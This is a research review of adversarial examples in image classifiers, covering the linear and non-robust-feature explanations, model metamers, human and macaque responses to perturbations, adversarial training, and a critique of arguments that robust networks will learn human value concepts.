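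The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) turns the argument round and gives a change per pixel that exactly reverses the score of a linear classifier with two categories:

2 |*w* · *x*| / ‖*w*‖₁

Here ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This sum tends to grow with the number of inputs, so the change needed to reverse the label shrinks unless the score grows as fast. But a reversed label is an error only if the true category has stayed the same, so a classifier whose weights matched the true rule exactly could not make this error, however many inputs it had. The arithmetic explains why tiny changes are enough to reverse a label, but not why the classifier's weights differ from the criteria people use.

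Deep networks are not weighted sums of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them, because designers choose components that respond in nearly linear ways and are therefore easy to train. To test this, they calculated the slope of the loss at each pixel and took a single step:

*η* = *ε* × sign(slope of the loss)

This "fast gradient sign method" would work poorly if the slope changed direction after a very short distance. On handwritten digits, with an *ε* of 0.25, it raised one deep network's error rate to 89.4%. It also worked on GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, with an *ε* corresponding to the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

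*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether networks are linear between an image and its altered version. Many networks divide the space of images into regions, and within each region the scores are an exactly linear function of the pixels. The image and its altered version lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction, so the linear account is not literally true. A score can still rise steadily through many regions if the slopes in them are mostly similar, and the success of the one-step method suggests that they often are.

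A rival explanation is that adversarial images follow from the errors a classifier makes anyway. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved for a simple artificial dataset that any classifier's error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error. This limit follows from the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. If the mislabelled points make up 1% of a sphere in 150,528 dimensions and form a single cap, a random point is on average only about 0.6% of the radius away from the cap. Any other arrangement of the errors would bring them closer. However, photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so the figure doesn't directly apply to them.

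### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

The linear account may also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with another's. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found a single, barely visible pattern that changes a network's label for most natural images and also works on other networks. Similar weights could explain this too, but the question remains of what the weights respond to in a photograph. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues suggested that networks learn similar weights because photographs contain faint patterns that predict the category. People don't notice these patterns, but training rewards a network for using anything that predicts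 the label.

Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature as any number computed from the image. With two categories, coded as *y* = +1 for dogs and *y* = −1 for cats, a feature *f* is useful if the average of *y* × *f(x)* is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each image. For example, a measure of ear shape might average 0.6 and fall to 0.4 under attack. A faint pattern in the fur might average 0.5 and fall to −3, so that it points to the wrong animal. They call a feature like the fur pattern useful but non-robust.

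Their main experiment tested whether such features are enough to learn from:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. They gave each training picture a target category, either at random or by a fixed rule that always replaced one category with the same other one.
3. They perturbed the picture slightly until the network assigned it the target category.
4. They labelled the perturbed picture with its target, so a picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".
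5. They trained a new network on these pictures only, then tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, nearly every label in the perturbed sets looks wrong. In the last row, a network that had learned from the visible objects would have called real dogs "cat" and scored close to zero. The new network scored higher, so it must have learned something about cats from what the perturbations added to pictures of dogs. The explanation also fits how perturbations made for one network can mislead others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with fixed-rule targets, and the original perturbations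 most often misled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain no patterns that help a network classify unaltered images. He searched for perturbations that produced the target label in one network while ten others kept the correct label. These worked on the chosen network 98.6% of the time, but they produced the target label in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for perturbations made in the usual way. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with them, the new network classified 2.5% of the original test pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% for the usual perturbations.

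Nakkiran also produced this vulnerability to small changes in data without faint patterns. The pictures were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and a tenth had the wrong label. A simple rule could have withstood changes of 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained until it fitted even the wrong labels changed its answer for nearly every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that many perturbations, not all, work through predictive features, so removing the other faults would not solve the problem. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer to other networks and that a new network learned nothing from them, as their account predicts. The reply is fair, but it leaves a weaker thesis than their title suggests. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accordingly separates perturbations that use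 predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

Another objection is that the new network may have learned partly from robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that the perturbations also add faint traces of these features. In the version with random targets, the traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. They are a less likely explanation when the targets follow a fixed rule, because the much stronger visible features then consistently indicate the wrong answer.

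How a network learns also matters. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted non-robust features from networks trained with labels and built pictures that contained only these features. On small ImageNet pictures, a network trained with labels kept 65% of the accuracy it would have had with the originals, while a network that learned by removing noise from pictures kept only 14%. With robust features, the figures were 88% and 86%. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. Their test doesn't rule out that other ways of learning find faint patterns of their own. The shortcuts also still matter for most classifiers, because most learn from labels.

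The perturbations may be less foreign to human vision than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), averaging the perturbations computed for many networks made frog-like shapes appear in one case. Perhaps a single network's perturbation looks like noise partly because patterns specific to that network hide the ones that networks share.

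### How far the representation moves

The two systems in the cup-and-mug example had the same representation but different readouts. A perturbation leaves a network's readout unchanged, so the label can change only if the representation does. A small change in the representation would be enough if it crossed a nearby boundary between labels. To find out how large the change is, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) compared the units active before and after a perturbation in CaffeNet, a network much like AlexNet, in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They calculated the share of units active for both versions of an image, out of all the units active for either.

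| Layer | Perturbation computed to change the label | Perturbation computed to imitate another image |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 94% | 78% |
| Third | 85% | 60% |
| Fifth | 70% | 33% |
| Last layer before the scores | 39% | 12% |

The middle column describes the ordinary case, in which the search aims only for a wrong label. The network represents the two versions of the image almost identically in the layers near the input, but the representations differ more with each layer. By the last representation, most of the units active for at least one version are active for only one, so the readout receives quite different input from what the original photograph produced.

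The right-hand column comes from a stronger kind of perturbation that Sabour and colleagues invented. They chose a source image, such as a car, and an unrelated guide image, such as a dog. They then looked for an image *I* that minimised

‖*φ(I)* − *φ(guide)*‖²

while no pixel differed from the source by more than 10 of the 255 brightness steps. People still see the car, with hardly any trace of the dog. In CaffeNet's last representation before the scores, however, the distance to the guide fell to about 12% of what it had been. Among 100 random pairs, the network gave the altered image the guide's label 95 times and the source's label never. In 71% of pairs, the altered image even had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide, so its representation looked like that of an ordinary photograph of a dog.

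Perturbations aimed only at the label don't go this far. They usually leave the image's representation at some distance from those of natural images in the new category, so a school bus relabeled "ostrich" has crossed the category boundary without coming close to the real ostriches. Because the imitated guide was an unrelated picture, 12% is also roughly the share of active units that two unrelated images have in common. By comparison, the 39% in the ordinary case indicates a large but incomplete change in the representation.

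These results are also hard to explain with either account of adversarial perturbations. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, the distance to the guide never fell below 80% of its original value. The linear account therefore does not explain how one image's representation can come so close to another's. Predictive patterns in photographs do not explain it either, because the method also worked on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In one such network, the distance in the last representation again fell to 12%. Something about the layered design seems to make large shifts in the representation possible, and training may then determine which of them lead to a particular label.

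For this pair of images, the person and the network therefore disagree about similarity as well as the label. A person finds the two versions of the car almost identical, while the network's late layers place them far apart. How visual cortex responds to such images is a separate question.

### Why scores on natural photographs stay high

RSA and encoding models normally use unaltered photographs, which may hardly vary in the direction of an adversarial perturbation. Suppose a network describes each photograph by 100 features that vary independently and equally, and a person's visual system uses 99 of the same features. The squared distances between photographs in the two systems then have a correlation of √(99/100), or about 0.995. An encoding model could score even higher by giving the extra feature no weight.

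The extra feature could be a sum of all 150,528 input values, with weights of equal size and mixed signs. If the input values vary independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.25, changing each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign moves this feature by 0.01 × 388 / 0.25, or 15.5 standard deviations. Two unrelated photographs are typically only √200, or 14.1, apart on all 100 features together. If the perturbation doesn't change the other 99 features, a photograph of a retriever is further from its altered copy than from a photograph of a bus in the network's representation, while a person's representations of the two versions are the same. The correlation over unaltered photographs is still 0.995.

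Neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other, so the true numbers would differ. But the example works with any feature that varies modestly among photographs and that a coordinated change can push far outside its usual range. Testing on held-out photographs wouldn't reveal this, because the feature stays within its usual range in those too. Even including an altered picture would have little effect on an average over pairs, because adding one to the 92 pictures that Jozwik and colleagues used would create only 92 new pairs out of 4,278, or about 2%.

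### Images that a network treats as the same

A network can also ignore differences that are obvious to people. In an early example, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images that had to match only a label. People could not recognise the images at all, but networks assigned them to familiar categories with 99.99% confidence.

Model metamers are a stricter test because they match the activity of a whole layer. The name comes from research on colour, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because they excite the eye's receptors equally. Any layer with fewer units than the image has input values must have metamers of some kind. AlexNet's last representation has 4,096 units, so around any image of 150,528 values there are at least 146,432 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the representation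 the same, to a first approximation. Human vision also discards information, and model metamers test whether it discards the same information as the network.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made each metamer from an image of pure noise. A program adjusted the pixels until activity in a chosen layer of a network nearly matched the activity a natural photograph produced there. Activity in these networks flows only forwards, so the match carries over to all later layers and to the label, but earlier layers can still respond quite differently. They kept a metamer only if its match was far closer than the match between random photographs and the network gave it the same label as the original photograph.

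People then saw each photograph or metamer, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 pictures of object categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The researchers tested five standard networks and five trained on larger collections. About 20 people took part in each experiment.

Metamers from the first layers looked almost the same as the original photographs. People recognised fewer metamers as the matched layer got later, and their accuracy was near chance for the latest layers. The networks recognised these metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise to people. People's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern.

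The standard networks produced unrecognisable metamers from their late layers even though four of the five then ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th and 11th on Brain-Score's neural tests, which measure how well a network predicts brain activity. Networks trained without labels also produced unrecognisable late-layer metamers, as did networks trained on repainted photographs to reduce their texture bias. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than natural images.

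Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Like people, the other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across network layers, the metamers that other networks recognised best were also the ones people recognised best. Much of the image variation that a late layer discards therefore seems specific to that network. Adversarial perturbations, by contrast, often transfer between networks, so networks are more alike in the changes they are oversensitive to than in the changes they discard.

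The test is fair even though the search starts from noise, because a network that ignored only what people ignore would have no unrecognisable metamers. When the researchers made the search favour smooth images, people recognised more of the results, but still far fewer than natural images. Passing the test would prove little, however, since a system that copied its input would pass, because each photograph's only metamer would be the photograph itself.

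It is harder to rule out that each person has peculiar blind spots, as a network does. If researchers could compute an image that produced the same late activity in one person's brain as a photograph of a dog, other people might see only noise. Nobody can search for such an image, because that requires access to all the connections and activity involved. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to a network's training or design can greatly reduce its peculiar blind spots, so a recognition system need not have so many. *MAME* explores metamers more directly, using people's perceptual judgments, which require no access to the brain's connections.

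## Are people and visual cortex really unaffected by adversarial images?

Nobody can compute an adversarial perturbation from a person's brain, but a perturbation computed for one network often misleads another, so researchers can test whether it also misleads people. People are commonly said to be unaffected, but whether that is true depends on what counts as being misled. Someone shown a perturbed picture of a cat might see a dog, or might still see a cat but lean slightly towards "dog" when forced to choose. Most of the evidence that people are affected is of the second kind.

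### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make the perturbations likely to work on people. They computed each one to mislead ten networks at once, because a perturbation that works on many networks is more likely to work on another. They also added a layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as human sight does away from the centre of gaze. No pixel value could change by more than 32 of the 255 brightness steps. People can notice a change this large, but when given unlimited time they generally still named the original object.

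The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of noise patterns. They then chose between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its overall strength. The upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that had not been used to make them, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of those networks' labels.

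People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appear to be the same data and puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 did worse with the upright perturbations.

More mistakes might only mean that the perturbation hid a useful detail, such as the shape of an ear. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. They limited the perturbation of these pictures to 40 brightness steps. If the perturbation had no effect, people would choose the target category half the time, but they chose it significantly more often for all three pairs of categories.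 Their slower answers showed no significant bias.

The perturbations evidently contain something that human vision associates with the target category. But the participants couldn't answer "aeroplane", so the result doesn't show that anyone saw a dog. Elsayed and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect should fade with longer viewing. The brain's feedback connections may correct the error, given enough time. Or people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations that nobody can find by searching networks without feedback connections.

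### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people could work out why a network had given an image a strange label. They used 48 images that Nguyen and colleagues had generated and that AlexNet confidently labelled as familiar objects. These images have no perturbation size because they were generated from scratch rather than by altering photographs. In the first experiment, 200 people saw each image with AlexNet's label and another chosen at random, and tried to "think like a machine". They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

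Zhou and Firestone ran several variations, including one that offered all 48 labels and asked, "What is this?" For most variations, they reported the proportion of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. The proportions were high, such as 90% for the "What is this?" version. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and calculated how often the average person agreed with the network.

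| Images | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 generated images | Network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| The same | Network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| The same | Network's label among 48 | 10% | 2% |
| The same, asking "What is this?" | One of 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static | Which of 8 images fits a label | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | One of 9 other digits | 16% | 11% |
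| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | Network's label or a random one | 73% | 50% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects | Network's label or a random one | 60% | 50% |

The test for each person was easy to pass, so 90% of people could count as above chance even though average agreement with the network was only 10%. Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 images will agree with the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who agreed twice or more as above chance, along with half of those who agreed once. By this method, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as above chance. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on half or more of the images.

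Ten percent is still about five times chance. Dujmović and colleagues found that much of the agreement came from a few images that clearly resembled their labels, such as one of a chain-link fence. Others shared a colour or a simple shape with the category. For example, AlexNet labelled an image with a glowing orange curve "volcano", and a person who has to choose between "volcano" and some random object can choose the same label from the colour alone. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

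To test this explanation, the researchers gave people four labels for each of ten images. When the three wrong labels were random, agreement was 49.8%, against a chance level of 25%. When the wrong labels fitted the image's visible features, agreement fell to 28.5%. For the orange curve, these labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network's 1,000 labels included all three, yet it was over 99% confident in "volcano".

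Agreement also depended on which images the researchers used. With the least convincing of five images generated for each category, people did worse than chance. Dujmović and colleagues then made new static-like images and asked people to match one of three to a category. People did not match any image to its category significantly more often than chance. In another experiment, the researchers used images to which nearly all of ten networks gave the same wrong label, and these labels again fitted the visible features. Two networks picked at random agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time.

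Zhou and Firestone's results show that people can see some of what determines a network's label. But they don't show that people would use the same label unprompted, and most of the experiments asked people to guess the machine's label. For the altered digits, people had to pick a digit other than the one they saw, so a correct answer didn't mean the alteration had fooled them. The patches in the corners of photographs sometimes looked like small pictures of the target object, which people could recognise while still seeing the main object correctly.

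### Small perturbations without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller changes, from 2 to 16 brightness steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. In each trial, people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given category. In two of the three experiments, the photograph showed something outside that category. For example, someone might have to choose which of two nearly identical pictures of a vase looked more like a cat, so recognising the vase would not help.

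Nearly 400 people took part in each experiment. In the first, the photograph showed the named category, and the network scored one version as more typical of that category than the other. People agreed with the network 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, one version was perturbed towards a different category and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right. The bias towards the network's answer was 5 to 7 points.

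The third experiment also showed a bias of 5 to 7 points, which a preference for cleaner pictures cannot explain. One version of each image was perturbed towards one category, such as "elephant", and the other towards a second, such as "clock". In some blocks of trials people were asked to choose the more elephant-like version, and in others the more clock-like one. Someone who always chose the cleaner picture would match the network's classification on one question but not on the other, so they would show no overall bias. The bias in all three experiments grew with the size of the perturbation.

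The influence could be very weak. Suppose a person compares how cat-like the two versions seem, and the difference they perceive varies randomly from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. An average difference of only 0.13 in favour of one version is enough for the person to choose it 55% of the time. If the vase is many standard deviations away from looking like a cat, a shift of this size won't make anyone call it a cat, though the same perturbation can be enough to change a network's label.

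These experiments are good evidence that people can detect, without knowing it, some of the patterns that networks use. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks both pick up statistical regularities of natural images, and they found that perturbations match human choices better when they are made using networks that rely more on shape. The results fit Ilyas and colleagues' view that many perturbations work through patterns that predict the category, and they suggest that people give at least some of these patterns a very small weight rather than none.

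Reznik and colleagues cite work by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) among the evidence that images optimised to control robust networks also affect human behaviour. A robust network has learned to resist many faint patterns, so a perturbation that changes its label probably has to alter something more visible. That makes it harder to tell whether people who report the new label are mistaken. If the perturbation has added enough dog-like features to the picture, "dog" may be a reasonable label for the new image rather than a mistake shared by the person and the network.

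### What brain scans can add

A perturbation might change activity in visual cortex without changing people's answers. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned 14 people with fMRI as they looked at 48 pictures of faces and objects. The participants saw the pictures unaltered, with random noise, or with one of two kinds of perturbation that made a 19-layer network label every picture "gibbon". The perturbations could change a pixel value by up to 48 brightness steps. Participants pressed a button whenever two pictures in a row both showed living things or both showed non-living things.

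Their accuracy was 97.5% with the original pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% with the two kinds of perturbation, and 99.2% with random noise. These differences were not statistically significant. However, the question was coarse. Half of the pictures were faces of people or animals, and anyone who mistook one of those for a gibbon would still have correctly classified it as living.

Han and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between brain responses to different pictures with the distances between the network's responses to unaltered pictures. In several visual areas, the two sets of distances correlated significantly when people saw perturbed pictures, but not when they saw pictures with random noise. The researchers suggest that early visual cortex may represent adversarial noise distinctively and that a later stage corrects for it.

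That is possible, but the evidence is weak. The correlations were small, the scans were noisy, and even for the unaltered pictures, the brain's responses did not correlate significantly with the network's distances. That comparison should have worked best, so its failure makes the others hard to interpret.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues compared brain scans with AlexNet more directly in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). They made two new images from each of 40 photographs. One was a slightly altered version that people recognised but AlexNet mislabelled. The other looked like noise to people, but AlexNet gave it the original photograph's label with more than 99% confidence.

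The researchers calculated the distances between responses to the 40 photographs in V1 to V4 and in an object-selective area further along. They compared these with the distances for the 40 altered versions and for the 40 noise images. In all five areas, the distances for the altered photographs matched the originals more closely than those for the noise images. This agrees with what people see. But the altered photographs had nearly the same pixels as the originals, so early visual areas should respond to them similarly whether or not the person recognises anything. The study had only three participants, one of them an author.

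More surprisingly, AlexNet's first six layers also represented the altered photographs as more like the originals than the noise images were, even though the network gave these altered photographs the wrong labels. The seventh layer showed no significant difference, and the noise images matched better only in the output. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a mismatch between the network's representations and its "perception", because they expected at least one earlier layer to group images as the labels do.

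A less puzzling explanation is that labels can change while the distances that RSA compares hardly do, as in the example of the drinking vessels. AlexNet may be a real case of this, since altering the photographs changed their labels but preserved most of the distances between them. The match between altered and original photographs still declined from the early layers to the late ones, so the effect of the perturbations did grow inside the network.

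### Sensitive sites in a monkey's brain

fMRI averages over too many cells to show how much a perturbation can change the response of a few of them. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's IT and computed perturbations for each site separately. They couldn't calculate these from the monkey's own connections, so they built a model of the sites from a robust network. Each day they computed perturbations on the model, showed the altered pictures to the monkey, and used its responses to improve the model. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold.

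They measured the size of a perturbation *δ* as the square root of the sum of its squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size √3, or about 1.73. A perturbation of size 1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture in three colours would change each value by about two-thirds of a brightness step. Fifty people tried to tell whether two briefly shown pictures were identical. They detected changes of size 1 with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The participants were 97.4% accurate on pairs of obviously different pictures, so they were paying attention.

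The sensitivity of site *i* to perturbations no larger than *ε* is

*s(i, ε)* = average over images of max |*r(x)* − *r(x + δ)*| / *σ*

where *r* is the site's response and *σ* is the standard deviation of its responses to unaltered images. A value of 1 means that a perturbation can change the response by as much as it typically varies from one photograph to another. Dividing by *σ* makes it possible to compare firing rates with the activity of network units.

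In the last layer before the scores of a standard ResNet-50, perturbations changed the average unit's activity by more than ten times its normal variation. The monkey's IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than those units, which agrees with the usual belief that brains are more robust. But units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The gap between the IT sites and these robust units could be larger than measured, because the researchers searched for perturbations with full knowledge of the networks' connections but only an approximate model of the monkey's brain.

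The perturbations could also overturn a site's preferences. One site responded weakly to dogs, but a perturbation of size 2.5 made it respond to a picture of a dog as strongly as to its preferred category. Across 17 sites, this took a perturbation of average size about 4. At size 10, the altered pictures produced 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for pictures from the preferred category, yet they usually didn't look like members of that category. A site's preference for a category is therefore much less stable than recordings with ordinary photographs suggest.

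Guo and colleagues found it paradoxical that human and monkey vision seems robust when its individual parts are so sensitive. They suggested that behaviour might be less robust than people think, or that later processing might correct the errors. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox unless each category depends on a few cells. If the brain reads out a category from many cells together, a large change in one of them may not matter. They added that robust parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

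Suppose a readout averages the responses of 100 cells that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, so that the average has a standard deviation of 0.1. A perturbation that shifts one cell by a full standard deviation moves the average by 0.01, a tenth of the average's standard deviation. If another perturbation shifted every cell by 0.1 in the same direction, each cell's response would change little, but the average would move by 0.1, its full standard deviation. Guo and colleagues searched for the first kind of perturbation, while one designed to change what an animal reports would look more like the second.

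Nobody tested what the monkey saw, so Lonnqvist and colleagues were only assuming that the perturbations hadn't fooled it. Other experiments have changed the behaviour of both people and monkeys, but with much larger perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues describe work by Yuan and colleagues (2020), who used a network fitted to face-selective cells to alter pictures towards a target category, including human faces towards monkey faces. Guo and colleagues put the size of those changes at 21 to 43 on their scale, and they put the brief-exposure experiment's limit of 32 brightness steps at 48.7. Guo and colleagues also cite an argument that the test means little above about 20, because one could change people's answers by pasting the other object into the picture.

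### From robust neurons to human values

In online discussions of AI safety, some people use the monkey recordings to argue that a machine should be able to learn human value concepts as robustly as people do. They cite the finding that robust networks are about as hard to disturb as neurons in a primate's visual cortex. They reason that people learn concepts such as fairness and kindness with brains made of similar neurons, and that these concepts seem stable enough to guide people's lives. On this view, adversarial examples give no special reason to expect machines to do worse.

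The recordings support part of this. They are evidence against the idea that artificial units must be far more fragile than biological ones, and training alone made the artificial units more robust. Robust training also rules out some wrong concepts by pushing a network away from faint, easily disturbed patterns and towards features people are more likely to notice.

But the comparison covers only 21 sites in one monkey, and the robustness of single units doesn't guarantee that the whole system is robust. The robust networks also make many mistakes. Reznik and colleagues used four of the best available, which correctly classified between 71% and 80% of a sample of ImageNet photographs, but only between 42% and 62% under a strong attack limited to 4 brightness steps.

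A deeper problem is that robustness measures how much an input must change before a system relabels it, not which concept the system uses to label it. Suppose that, for the two systems that name drinking vessels by width and by handle, every width and every handle measurement is 10 units above or below average. No change smaller than 10 units alters a label in either system, so the two are equally robust. They still disagree about half the vessels, and making either system more robust would not reduce that disagreement.

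Reznik and colleagues found disagreements of this kind in real networks. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two robust networks to prefer different categories. Sixty people then chose between the same two categories. Each network's choices matched people's between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority answer of other people predicted an individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time. Even when all ten people who judged a picture agreed, no network matched their answer clearly more often than chance.

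The four networks' average agreement with people had to be 50%, because whenever one network in a pair agrees with a person, the other must disagree. A single network could still have scored much higher. In simulations, a network whose category judgments matched people's agreed with them about 86% of the time, and none of the four real networks came close to that. The researchers also tested 17 other robust networks, which were not bound by this constraint because they had not been used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. More robust networks did not agree with people significantly more, though 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

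A supporter of the argument could reply that the training examples are meant to select the concept, not robustness. This version is better, but it depends on the choice of examples. Suppose people label thousands of actions as kind or unkind, and onlookers approve of nearly all the kind ones. A network could learn either "kind" or "approved of" from these examples and apply either concept robustly. To tell which it had learned, researchers would have to test it on kind actions that people disapprove of and unkind ones that they approve of.

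The robust networks met a standard set by monkey neurons, which is a problem for the argument because having such neurons doesn't give a monkey human concepts. The macaques that Wang discusses, for example, failed to generalise rules that depend on human culture. Concepts such as fairness seem likely to depend on culture at least as much, and no experiment on visual perturbations has tested whether a network can learn them.

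## Are networks that resemble the brain more closely harder to fool?

Small perturbations to an image rarely change what people see, so they might also be less likely to change the labels assigned by a network with a more brain-like encoding. Training a network to resist perturbations might also make its encoding more brain-like. Researchers have tested both ideas by changing how they train networks. They have also compared large numbers of trained networks, which can show whether the two properties tend to occur together but not whether one causes the other.

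### Training on the worst perturbation

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network robust. For each batch of training photographs, the program repeats two steps:

1. It keeps the weights fixed and searches for the small perturbation of each photograph that most increases the loss, the measure of the network's error.
2. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed photographs, which keep their correct labels.

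The aim is to find the weights that minimise

average over images of max loss(*x* + *δ*, *y*)

where *y* is the correct label and the perturbation *δ* changes no input value by more than *ε*. The search only approximates the worst perturbation, and it makes training much slower. The four robust networks that Reznik and colleagues used to make their test pictures had learned from perturbations of up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps. For each of these, the program took three small steps along the slope of the loss.

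A classifier that computes a weighted sum of its input values illustrates what adversarial training favours. Changing each input by at most *ε* can reduce the correct category's lead by up to *ε* × ‖*w*‖₁, where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights behind that lead. Suppose one classifier detects a faint pattern with a weight of 0.01 on each of 10,000 inputs, which gives the correct category a lead of 1. Another detects a clear edge with a weight of 0.02 on each of 500 inputs, for a lead of 0.8. Ordinary training selects the first because its lead is larger. Adversarial training selects the second, because a perturbation of 4 brightness steps (*ε* = 4/255) can reduce its lead by only 0.16, but can reduce the first classifier's lead by 1.57, which reverses the label.

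Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still labels correctly under attack. Reznik and colleagues give these figures for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with perturbations of up to 4 brightness steps:

| Robust network | No attack | 100-step search | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
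| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

In 2026, Reznik and colleagues still counted these among the best networks of their kind. Even so, AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, turned 22% of Swin-L's correct answers and 41% of ResNet-101's into wrong ones. The true shares could be higher, because a better search might find perturbations that AutoAttack misses.

The choice of attack matters especially for claims about brain-like networks. Some networks resist attacks that follow the slope of the loss only because their slopes are misleading. Hoak and colleagues had to exclude seven networks with a front end that imitates V1 because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. They suspect earlier tests overstated how robust these networks were.

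Training on pictures with text doesn't seem to remove the weakness, though the evidence is less direct. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) used networks trained this way, among others, to predict brain activity. With CLIP, a barely visible perturbation pushed the predicted response of the brain's face area well outside its expected range. BLIP2, also trained on pictures with text, was steadier than some other networks, but all the networks without adversarial training were highly sensitive to even the smallest perturbations in the study. These results measure changes in predicted brain activity, so they can't be compared with the percentages of correct labels above.

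### Training networks on monkey recordings

The most direct test is to make a network more like the brain and see whether it becomes more robust. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, recorded from IT in six macaques. They then continued training networks to bring their late representations closer to the recordings while preserving their accuracy at recognising objects. How closely the networks matched IT varied with the training conditions. They checked the match on animals whose recordings they had not used in training, using two sets of images with different statistics.

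How closely a network matched inferior temporal (IT) cortex correlated strongly with how well it agreed with human behaviour. The training also made the networks more robust to adversarial perturbations. This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of unrelated networks, because the researchers produced the differences in how well the networks matched IT.

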